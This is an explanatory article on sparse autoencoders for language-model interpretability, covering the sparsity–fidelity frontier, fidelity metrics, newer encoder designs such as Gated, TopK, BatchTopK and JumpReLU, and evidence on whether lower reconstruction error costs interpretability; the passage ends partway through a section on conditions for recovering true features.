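# Sparsity, reconstruction and interpretability in sparse autoencoders: does lower reconstruction error cost interpretability?

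## What do sparsity and fidelity mean, and how is the frontier drawn?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a short list of active units. Ideally, each unit, or latent, stands for one concept that a person could name, and the contributions of the active latents add up to the original activity. The list should be short (sparsity) and the activity rebuilt from it should match the original (fidelity), but these goals conflict. For any one design, a longer list generally gives a closer match, and the sparsity–fidelity frontier is the curve of the best match at each length. The curve alone does not show whether a closer match also makes the latents harder to interpret.

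### Features, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Much interpretability research assumes that models store concepts as directions in this space (the linear representation hypothesis). *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of arrows for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A concept that the model itself represents in this way is called a feature.

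A model would be easy to read if every feature had its own neuron, a single entry in the list, but often it does not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, while a unit that stands for a single concept is monosemantic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) observe that polysemantic neurons are an obstacle because no concise description fits them.

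The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Using these directions causes interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active at the same time. If features are rarely active, they seldom interfere. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it kept four, arranged as two opposite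 pairs. At 90% sparsity, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore define superposition by the overlap of the feature directions and by whether a decoder can still recover the features, without reference to neurons. They also point out that the features of a trained network are usually unknown. This is a difficulty for all work on SAEs, because the latents can't be checked against the true features.

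### From an activation to a code and back

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation **x** into a code **f**, and a decoder, which turns the code into a reconstruction **x̂**. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder compares the activation with one pattern per latent (the rows of $W_{enc}$) and adds a bias. The nonlinearity σ then sets most of the results to zero. In the simplest SAEs, σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, and adds up the results. These columns form the dictionary, and the number of columns is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries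 of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Early papers also called latents "features". Lieberum and colleagues distinguish the two terms, because a latent may not capture a feature of the model.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, with weight λ. The most direct penalty would be the number of active latents, but that number changes in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Early SAEs therefore penalised the sum of the latents' values, the L1 norm. Training could lower this penalty without making the code sparser by shrinking every value and lengthening the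 decoder's directions to compensate, so SAEs usually keep each direction at length one.

A small example shows the parts at work. Take an activation with two entries, x = (3, −0.4), and an SAE with four latents whose directions are A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (0, −1). These are two opposite pairs, as in the toy network at 80% sparsity. Let the encoder use the same four directions, with a bias of −0.5 on each latent, and let the decoder's bias be zero. The encoder then computes

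- A: 3 − 0.5 = 2.5
- B: −3 − 0.5 = −3.5
- C: −0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9
- D: 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1

The ReLU removes the three negative values and leaves the code (2.5, 0, 0, 0), with one latent active. The decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0). The squared error is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41. (Part of it arises because the bias has cut A's value from 3 to 2.5, a side effect that later designs avoid.)

With the encoder's biases set to zero, latent D fires as well, the code becomes (3, 0, 0, 0.4), and the reconstruction is exact. λ determines which of the two codes has the lower loss. At λ = 1, the sparse code has the lower loss, 0.41 + 2.5 = 2.91, compared with 0 + 3.4 = 3.4 for the denser one. At λ = 0.1, the denser code has the lower loss, 0.34 compared with 0.66.

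However, with zero biases, these four directions reconstruct *every* two-dimensional activation exactly, using at most two latents each time. The zero error is therefore not evidence that A or D stands for anything.

### Counting latents and measuring error

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the number of latents with a nonzero value, averaged over many inputs. The first code above has an L0 of 1 and the second an L0 of 2. A lower L0 means a sparser code, so "high sparsity" means a low L0.

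Fidelity has four measures in common use. Two of them look only at the activations:

- *Mean squared error* is the squared distance between activation and reconstruction, averaged over many inputs. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so raw values from different layers are hard to compare.
- *Fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) divides that error by the error of a trivial guess, the average activation, made every time. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than the guess. If the average activation in the example were (0, 0), the trivial guess would miss by 9.16 on that input, and the sparse code's 0.41 would be about 4.5% of it.

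The other two measure how the error affects the language model. The researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the model's remaining layers, and records its cross-entropy loss. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, in nats when the logarithm is natural.

- *Increase in the language model's loss* (delta LM loss) is the loss with the SAE spliced in minus the original loss. An increase of 0.3 nats per token means that the probability on the correct token falls, on a geometric average, to about 74% of its former value.
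- *Loss recovered* puts the same increase on a percentage scale:

$$1 - \frac{\text{loss with SAE} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with activation set to zero} - \text{original loss}}.$$

Loss recovered is 0% for an SAE that always outputs zeros and 100% for a perfect one. A high score can hide damage to the model, because the metric divides the increase in loss from the SAE by the increase from setting the activation to zero. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.3, and the loss with the activation set to zero is 10. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.3/8, or about 96%, although the SAE raises the loss by 0.3 nats per token. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 3.0, the same 0.3-nat increase would have scored 70%.

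The distortion is large in real models. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs at several sites in Gemma-7B, a language model from Google. These sites included the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads from and adds to) and the outputs of MLP sublayers, which are among the many components that add to that total. At layer 13, with an L0 of about 29 in both cases, the residual-stream SAE recovered 98.71% of the loss and the MLP SAE only 61.19%. Yet the first raised the model's loss by 0.36 nats and the second by less than 0.02. Setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss from 2.54 to 30.36, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, whereas setting one MLP output to zero barely raises it. At one attention site, an SAE whose L0 rounded to zero recovered 121% of the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced such scores above 100% to a mismatch between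 their data and Gemma's training data, which made it possible to lower the loss at that site by replacing the activation with a constant.

The results for OpenAI's largest SAE call for similar caution. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) spliced this 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss. But GPT-4's loss with the SAE in place was what would be expected of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

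It is harder to make a poor SAE look good on the increase in nats, which Lieberum and colleagues use as their primary measure. But the increase still depends on where in the model the SAE is applied. They found roughly comparable FVU across sites but consistently larger loss increases in the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because everything downstream depends on that stream, while one sublayer contributes only a small part of it. A fair comparison therefore uses SAEs from the same site.

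### Drawing the curve and reading it

To draw a frontier, researchers fix the design and the width, train SAEs at different sparsity levels, and plot each one's fidelity against its L0. They can set L0 directly in some designs, but in others they vary λ and measure the resulting L0.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues list eleven ReLU SAEs, each with 196,608 latents, for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B. Six of them form the frontier, in the sense that none of the other runs was at once sparser and more faithful:

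| L0 | Increase in loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 1.39 | 91.87% |
| 13.8 | 1.08 | 93.68% |
| 16.0 | 0.94 | 94.48% |
| 21.3 | 0.73 | 95.73% |
| 27.8 | 0.49 | 97.15% |
| 46.4 | 0.35 | 97.95% |

Adding active latents has diminishing returns. Going from about 10 to 28 reduces the added loss by 0.9 nats, but the next 19 reduce it by only 0.14. The five remaining SAEs lie above the curve. One of them had an L0 of 124.8 and still raised the loss by 0.39 nats, more than the SAE with an L0 of 46.4 did. Only 12.3% of its latents were alive, and the rest had almost stopped firing. A bad point on such a plot can therefore result from a training failure rather than from the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

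With L0 on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical, the ideal SAE would sit in the bottom-left corner. If one design's curve lies below another's, the lower one is usually considered better. The plot doesn't rank points on the *same* curve, so the choice between them looks like a matter of convenience. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reject the two assumptions behind this reading, that better reconstruction at a given L0 means a better SAE and that any sufficiently low L0 is as valid as any other. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs. They advise anyone who proposes a new method to compare it with a baseline at several L0 values in the usual range of 20 to 200, because many other scores also shift with sparsity.

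The plot became the standard yardstick largely because there was no better one. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would track interpretability, and tried the total information needed to describe the code and the leftover error. But SAEs with an L0 in the hundreds and a low error could score better on this measure than much sparser ones, and the scores did not generally match the researchers' judgement of how readable the latents were. They relied instead on a mix of manual inspection, firing frequencies, reconstruction error and toy models.

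### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

Reconstruction error can fall in two ways. Letting more latents fire reduces error by moving along the existing curve. Widening the dictionary or improving the design can lower the whole curve, so that error is lower at the same L0.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 SAEs that separates raising L0 from widening the dictionary. With *n* latents in total and *k* active on each input, the normalised error is

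$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k},$$

where α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. For 131,072 latents with 32 active, this gives an error of about 0.42. Doubling the active latents to 64 brings it down to about 0.37, a step along the curve. Keeping 32 active and making the dictionary eight times wider brings it to about 0.36, on a lower curve. The second term does not contain *n* at all. On this fit, then, widening alone can never bring the error at 32 active latents below about 0.20, and only a denser code lowers that floor.

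Increasing either *k* or the SAE's width far enough gives perfect reconstruction but no insight into the activations. As *k* approaches the number of dimensions in the activation, reconstruction becomes trivial, as in the four-latent example (and the formula no longer applies). For width, Gao and colleagues imagine an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent, which could give every possible activation its own latent. The error would be zero, but the dictionary would have no structure worth studying. Even at ordinary sizes, they think it unfair to compare errors across widths, because choosing among more latents conveys more information about the input and so makes a low error easier to reach.

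The frontier looks like a trade-off between fidelity and *interpretability* if one believes that denser codes are harder to read. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) start from this belief in *Jumping Ahead*. They say that a decomposition must be faithful to be useful and sparse to be interpretable, and that these two aims are in tension. Denser codes are harder to read partly because there is more to inspect. An analyst can look at 20 active latents on a token but hardly at 500, though the extra work does not make any single latent less clear.

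The stronger version of the argument concerns the latents themselves. If a model's features are rarely active, limiting the number of active latents should steer training towards those features. Under a looser limit, many different dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, and most of them are unrelated to the features. This is plausible, and it can be tested by raising L0 with width and design fixed and checking whether the latents become more mixed. But the argument does not establish how short a code should be. A code with fewer active latents than the input has active features also cannot give each feature its own latent. The argument does not apply directly when a wider dictionary or a better design lowers the error, because L0 need not rise.

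## How did newer autoencoders reconstruct more with the same number of active latents?

In 2024, researchers published four encoder designs (Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK) that reconstruct activations more accurately than the ReLU SAE at the same L0. The first three correct a fault in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, where whatever stops weak latents from firing also lowers the values of the strong ones. BatchTopK relaxes a restriction that TopK introduced.

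### How the L1 penalty shrinks values

Take an SAE with a single latent whose direction has length one, and an activation that lies *x* units along that direction. If the latent's value is *a*, the squared error is (x − a)² and the L1 penalty is λa, so training minimises

$$(x-a)^2 + \lambda a.$$

The derivative with respect to *a* is −2(x − a) + λ, which is zero at

$$a = x - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

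Training therefore holds the latent λ/2 below the value that would reconstruct the activation exactly, or at zero if *x* is below λ/2. Researchers call this shrinkage. In the four-latent example above, λ = 1 gives a reduction of 0.5, the same amount by which the bias of −0.5 lowered latent A, from 3 to 2.5.

In this simple case, the cut is the same size for every active latent. At λ = 1, the cut is 0.5, so a latent that should be 10 loses 5% of its value and one that should be 1 loses half. Reducing latent A from 3 to 2.5 makes the reconstruction less accurate without increasing sparsity, because the latent adds one to L0 at either value.

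Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured shrinkage in whole SAEs with a ratio γ in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their 2024 paper. Multiplying every reconstruction by 1/γ gives the lowest error that rescaling can achieve, so a γ of 1 means no shrinkage. For the ReLU SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, whose frontier appears in the table above, γ was 0.77 at an L0 of 10.4 and 0.87 at an L0 of 46.4. The best rescaling for the sparser SAE would have enlarged its reconstructions by 29%.

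Lowering λ reduces shrinkage but lets more latents fire. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al.) illustrates the problem with a latent whose response is high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes above zero, when the feature is absent. A ReLU passes on the low positive responses, and these false positives raise L0. A more negative bias removes them but subtracts the same amount from the correct responses.

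### Gated SAEs

A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly:

$$f(x) = \mathbf{1}[\pi(x) > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{mag}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{mag}),$$
$$\pi(x) = W_{gate}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{gate}.$$

The first factor is a gate, equal to 1 or 0 for each latent. The second is the latent's magnitude, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. In the four-latent example, suppose the gate keeps the bias of −0.5 and the magnitude has no bias. Latent A passes the gate, since 3 − 0.5 is positive, and keeps its full value of 3. Latent D fails, since 0.4 − 0.5 is negative. The code is (3, 0, 0, 0), and the squared error falls from 0.41 to 0.16 with L0 still at 1.

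The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}(f(x))\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi(x))\|_1 + \|x-\hat{x}_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi(x)))\|_2^2.$$

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. Because a gate that is either 0 or 1 provides no gradient, the penalty is computed on π, and the gate is 1 when π is positive. The third term trains the gate to select latents that are useful for reconstruction by requiring the positive entries of π to reconstruct the activation as well. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the values of π, which the penalty shrinks, don't distort the dictionary. λ still controls L0 only indirectly, so researchers must try several values of λ to reach the L0 they want.

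At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, Gated SAEs recovered about as much of the loss as ReLU SAEs while using less than half as many active latents. On the residual stream, a Gated SAE with 131,072 latents recovered 97.1% of the loss at an L0 of 12.3, while the ReLU SAE that matched it had 196,608 latents and an L0 of 27.8. At an L0 of 28, Gated SAEs raised the language model's loss by about 0.25 nats, roughly half the 0.49 nats of that ReLU SAE. On the MLP outputs, a Gated SAE recovered 87.8% of the loss at an L0 of 24.4, while a ReLU SAE recovered 87.2% at an L0 of 56.8. The ReLU SAEs had wider dictionaries to keep training compute equal, because the third loss term makes each Gated training step use up to 50% more compute.

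Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded from results like these on Gemma-7B, Pythia-2.8B and a one-layer model that, in typical settings and at many sites, Gated SAEs need half as many firing latents for comparable fidelity. They report an improvement at every site they tested in the main text, but list one MLP or residual-stream site in Gemma-7B as an exception in an appendix.

Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of the gain. "Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" froze a trained ReLU SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's value. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to Gated SAEs remained. The paper infers that Gated training also finds better encoder and decoder directions.

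A further test kept the SAEs' dictionaries but replaced their encoders with a search algorithm that chose which latents to use for each activation. With ten latents per activation, dictionaries from ReLU SAEs trained at an L0 near 100 reconstructed better than those from ReLU SAEs trained at an L0 near 10. This suggests that a heavy L1 penalty damages the dictionary directions as well as the latents' values, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues caution that many weakly firing latents may have inflated the L0 of the denser ReLU SAEs. Consistent with these results, Gao and colleagues found that it was sometimes better to train a ReLU SAE with a light penalty and cut off its weak latents afterwards than to train it with a heavy penalty.

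### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty at all. The encoder keeps the *k* largest responses to each activation and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2.$$

This loss doesn't push values down, so there is no shrinkage, and the researcher sets L0 by choosing *k*. An auxiliary loss trains latents that have stopped firing to reconstruct the remaining error. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without such measures, but only 7% died in their SAE of 16 million latents, which used them.

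With 32,768 latents, TopK SAEs reconstructed more at a given L0 than ReLU SAEs and about as much as Gated SAEs. On GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents at layer 8 also damaged the model's predictions less than the other designs at the same L0. As in the Gated experiments, shrinkage explained only part of the difference. When Gao and colleagues recomputed the best values for the latents that a ReLU SAE had activated, they closed only part of the gap to TopK.

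A TopK SAE reconstructs well only near the *k* it was trained with. Letting more latents fire after training reduces the error slightly at first, then increases it substantially. Adding one-eighth of the loss at 4*k* to the training loss at *k* mostly fixes this problem, but makes reconstruction at *k* slightly less accurate.

The fixed budget also wastes latents, because a token with little information gets as many as a complex one. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that constraining the average would be better. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) did this by sharing the budget across a batch. For a batch of *n* activations, the encoder keeps the *n* × *k* largest responses in the whole batch. The average L0 is then exactly *k* in training, but individual activations can use more or fewer latents. In one SAE, the number ranged from one to more than 80, with the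 low counts concentrated on the marker that opens each text.

Under this rule, whether a latent fires on one token depends, as a side effect, on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule after training with a fixed threshold, which is the smallest response the rule keeps in each batch, averaged over many batches.

They compared the designs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with *k* at 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK on both models, with 12,288 latents on GPT-2 small and 16,384 on Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2 small, it also had lower error than JumpReLU, the design described next, and increased the language model's loss less. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower error than JumpReLU at every *k*, but increased the loss less only at *k* = 16. They did not test whether BatchTopK's latents were interpretable, but assumed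 they would resemble TopK's.

### JumpReLU SAEs

A JumpReLU SAE keeps the simple encoder but gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Responses below the threshold become zero, and responses above it pass through unchanged:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0.$$

*H* is a step function, 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the penalty counts active latents directly. With a single latent whose correct value is *x*, keeping it at *x* adds λ to the loss, while dropping it adds x² in reconstruction error. The latent should therefore fire when *x* exceeds √λ, and its value should then be *x*, without the reduction that L1 causes.

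The difficulty lies in training the threshold. A tiny change in θ usually leaves the loss on a given input exactly the same, so that input provides no gradient. The *average* loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because raising θ switches the latent off on a few borderline inputs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its slope:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x - \hat{x}).$$

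Here π_i is the latent's response before the threshold, p_i(θ_i) is the density of those responses at the threshold, and d_i is the latent's direction. I_i measures how much the latent helps the reconstruction when it barely fires. The threshold rises if this help is less than λ on average and falls if it is more. Training estimates the slope from the responses in a narrow window around θ_i.

In JumpReLU SAEs, as in Gated SAEs, L0 normally depends on λ, so reaching a chosen L0 takes trial and error. Bussmann and colleagues consider this a major drawback of JumpReLU. But *Jumping Ahead* also describes a version with the penalty λ(‖f(x)‖₀/L0_target − 1)², and SAEs trained this way ended close to the chosen L0.

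The main experiments used 131,072 latents at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, on the residual stream and on attention and MLP outputs. At a given L0, JumpReLU raised the model's loss less than Gated did, and it matched or slightly outperformed TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the design a "mild improvement", which seems right. The ranking among these later designs is not settled, because the BatchTopK and JumpReLU papers each report results that favour their own design, on different models. The differences are much smaller than the improvement from ReLU to Gated.

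### Widening the dictionary

A wider dictionary reduces reconstruction error at the same number of active latents because there are more directions to choose from, so a few are more likely to fit a given activation closely. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 SAEs in which width helps more when more latents are active. Each doubling of the dictionary reduces the part of the error that depends on width by about 7% at 8 active latents, 11% at 32 and 14% at 128.

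Widening the dictionary reduces error slowly. At 32 active latents, a 128-fold increase in width, from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million, lowers the predicted error from 0.42 to 0.30. According to the same formula, the smaller dictionary would reach 0.30 with 256 active latents, eight times as many. A dictionary eight times as wide also needs about four times as many training tokens to converge, according to the trend that Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4. They found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error at a fixed *k*.

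*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Leask and colleagues that when the dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely. For example, a wide SAE may replace a general latent for punctuation marks with separate latents for full stops, question marks and commas.

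Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, are meant to keep the general latents. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested parts of the dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux},$$

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents only, and the last term is the auxiliary loss for dead latents. In the experiments on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the nested parts had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct every activation without help from the rest, which favours broad concepts, and later latents could specialise. BatchTopK set the average L0.

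At an L0 of 40, this design explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. At larger L0 values, however, the two raised the language model's loss by similar amounts. Training took about 50% longer, but Bussmann and colleagues report much less absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases where a more specific one activates instead.

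### Were the latents still interpretable?

The frontier plots show that the 2024 designs reconstruct more at a given L0, but they don't measure interpretability. To test whether Gated SAE latents were less interpretable than ReLU ones, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate latents from both without telling them which type each came from. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. They rated whether each latent was interpretable as "No", "Maybe" or "Yes", scored as 0, 1 and 2.

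The Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with an interval from 0 to 0.26, which the paper labels as 90% in the text and 95% in a figure caption. A one-sided test of whether Gated latents were more interpretable gave p = 0.06, so the study did not establish an advantage, but it is evidence against a substantial loss. The difference varied by site. Gated latents scored 0.40 higher on MLP outputs but 0.07 lower on the residual stream, where the interval ran from −0.28 to 0.12.

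This study has two weaknesses as a test of the trade-off. First, the raters were the researchers and their colleagues, and their judgements differed noticeably. Second, the analysis paired latents by model, layer, site and rater, but the paper does not report matching them by L0. If the Gated SAEs were sparser or denser than the SAEs they were compared with, the comparison mixes the effect of the design with that of sparsity.

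The human ratings in *Jumping Ahead* controlled for sparsity better. For each design, site and layer, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the SAEs with an L0 nearest to 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from each of the 81 SAEs, 405 in all, and gave JumpReLU, Gated and TopK latents similar ratings. With 135 latents per design, the 95% confidence interval for the share given a particular rating can extend about 8 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

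They also had Gemini Flash, a Google language model, describe 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and then predict from the descriptions how strongly each latent would fire. The correlation between predicted and actual values was slightly higher on average for JumpReLU than for Gated, but this difference was small compared with the variation among latents within each design. The comparison pooled SAEs with very different L0, so it doesn't show how the designs compare at matched sparsity. Gemini also made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions, which makes high scores easier to reach.

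Gao and colleagues compared TopK and ReLU SAEs of equal width at a similar L0, using an automated method that describes each latent by short patterns of tokens. Compared with the descriptions of ReLU latents, those of TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall (the share of actual firings they predicted) and at least 0.9 times the precision (the share of predicted firings that were correct). At least for simple token patterns, lower error at a similar L0 came with latents that were easier to describe.

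Latents that fire very often are the main exception. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that these latents tend to be less interpretable, though this tendency is weaker in sparser SAEs. They make up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most 78 of 131,072 latents. But 78 such latents would account for at least 7.8 of the active latents on an average token, a noticeable share when L0 is below 100. A random sample of 135 latents would probably include none of them, so the human ratings provide almost no evidence about them.

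Some of JumpReLU's lead over Gated SAEs may also come from this small group of frequent latents, which are harder to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that changing the loss to remove them might move JumpReLU's curve back towards that of Gated SAEs.

### Which designs are standard now

In *SynthSAEBench*, a test of SAEs on synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs as nearly equivalent and state of the art. A Gated SAE whose gate and magnitude share their directions is mathematically a JumpReLU SAE, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a trained BatchTopK SAE uses the JumpReLU function with one threshold for all its latents. These designs now differ mainly in how training sets the threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also avoid trial and error over λ by adjusting it automatically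 during training until a JumpReLU or L1 SAE reaches the chosen L0.

Recent work often starts from BatchTopK. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for all its SAEs, and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) combines it with Matryoshka training. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls Matryoshka SAEs a strong candidate for large dictionaries, but warns that they may not reuse the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels. Matching pursuit SAEs, a 2025 design that picks latents one at a time, reconstruct especially well, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that this did not come from learning the true features.

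## Can an autoencoder reconstruct well and still find the wrong features?

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still find the wrong features, because reconstruction error measures only how closely the contributions of the active latents add up to the activation, not whether each latent matches a true feature. In synthetic data, where researchers choose the features themselves, several standard designs explain most of the variance in the activations but recover hardly any of the features. The evidence from language models is less direct because nobody knows their true features.

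### Perfect reconstruction without features

The frontier has a meaningless solution at each end. Gao and colleagues imagined the one at the sparse end, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent. In two dimensions, 100 latents nearly achieve this. If their directions are evenly spaced around a circle, every activation lies within 1.8 degrees of one of them, and that latent alone can reconstruct it with a squared error of at most 0.1% of the activation's squared length. But if the model has two features at right angles, "red" and "square", a red square activates a latent that points between the two, a slightly redder square activates its neighbour, and no latent fires on everything red. Real SAEs don't get close to this solution, because the number of latents it requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

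At the dense end, the SAE copies the activation in arbitrary coordinates, as the four-latent example did once its biases were zero. Rotating all four directions together would change every latent but leave the error at zero, so the error can't be used to choose between rotations. On GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with 512 active latents scored worse than sparser ones on two tests of latent quality, one of which measured how well single latents matched 61 labelled concepts.

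SAEs in practical use lie well inside these limits, with tens or hundreds of active latents and some remaining error.

### Equal error, different information

Mean squared error depends on the size of the reconstruction error, not on where in the activation it falls. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves that two reconstructions can therefore have the same error and the same L0 but preserve different information. Deshpande measures information with linear readouts, which are formulas fitted to predict a label from the activations, with a penalty λ on large weights. Reconstructions preserve the information about a label if a readout fitted to them makes the same predictions as one fitted to the original activations.

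Two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are enough to show the effect:

| | First activation | Second activation | Total squared error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | – | – |
| SAE 1 | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 1 |
| SAE 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) | 0.25 | 1 |

Let the label be 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, and let λ be 0.5. On the originals, the best weight *w* minimises ½(w − 1)² + ½w², which gives w = 0.5 and a prediction of 0.5 for the first activation. SAE 2 leaves that activation unchanged, so the prediction stays at 0.5. For SAE 1, the best weight minimises ½(1.5w − 1)² + ½w², which gives a weight of 0.46 and a prediction of 0.69, a squared distortion of 0.037. With the opposite label, SAE 1 preserves the prediction and SAE 2 distorts it.

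This result is narrow, because the distortion disappears as λ approaches zero and neither dictionary is wrong, since both SAEs use the same two directions. But the result shows that error and L0 together don't determine which information a reconstruction preserves.

The same freedom exists in a real model. Deshpande trained pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents and about 32 active, and added the disagreement between readouts to the loss of one SAE in each pair. Across three pairs, this reduced the disagreement by 10.6% to 11.4% and the reconstruction error by at most 0.3%. Two SAEs with nearly the same sparsity and reconstruction error thus preserved measurably different information. In the one pair that Deshpande tested for cleaner latents, on Pythia-160M, the SAE that preserved more information did not have them. Probes restricted to five latents identified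 labelled concepts slightly less well with the new loss than without it.

### Conditions for finding the true features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out when a simplified SAE recovers the true features. In their model, each feature's value is zero with probability *S*, independently of the other features. The activation is $W_p x$, where *x* lists the feature values and the columns of $W_p$ are the feature directions. The SAE has no biases and no sparsity penalty, its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder, and it has at least as many latents as features.

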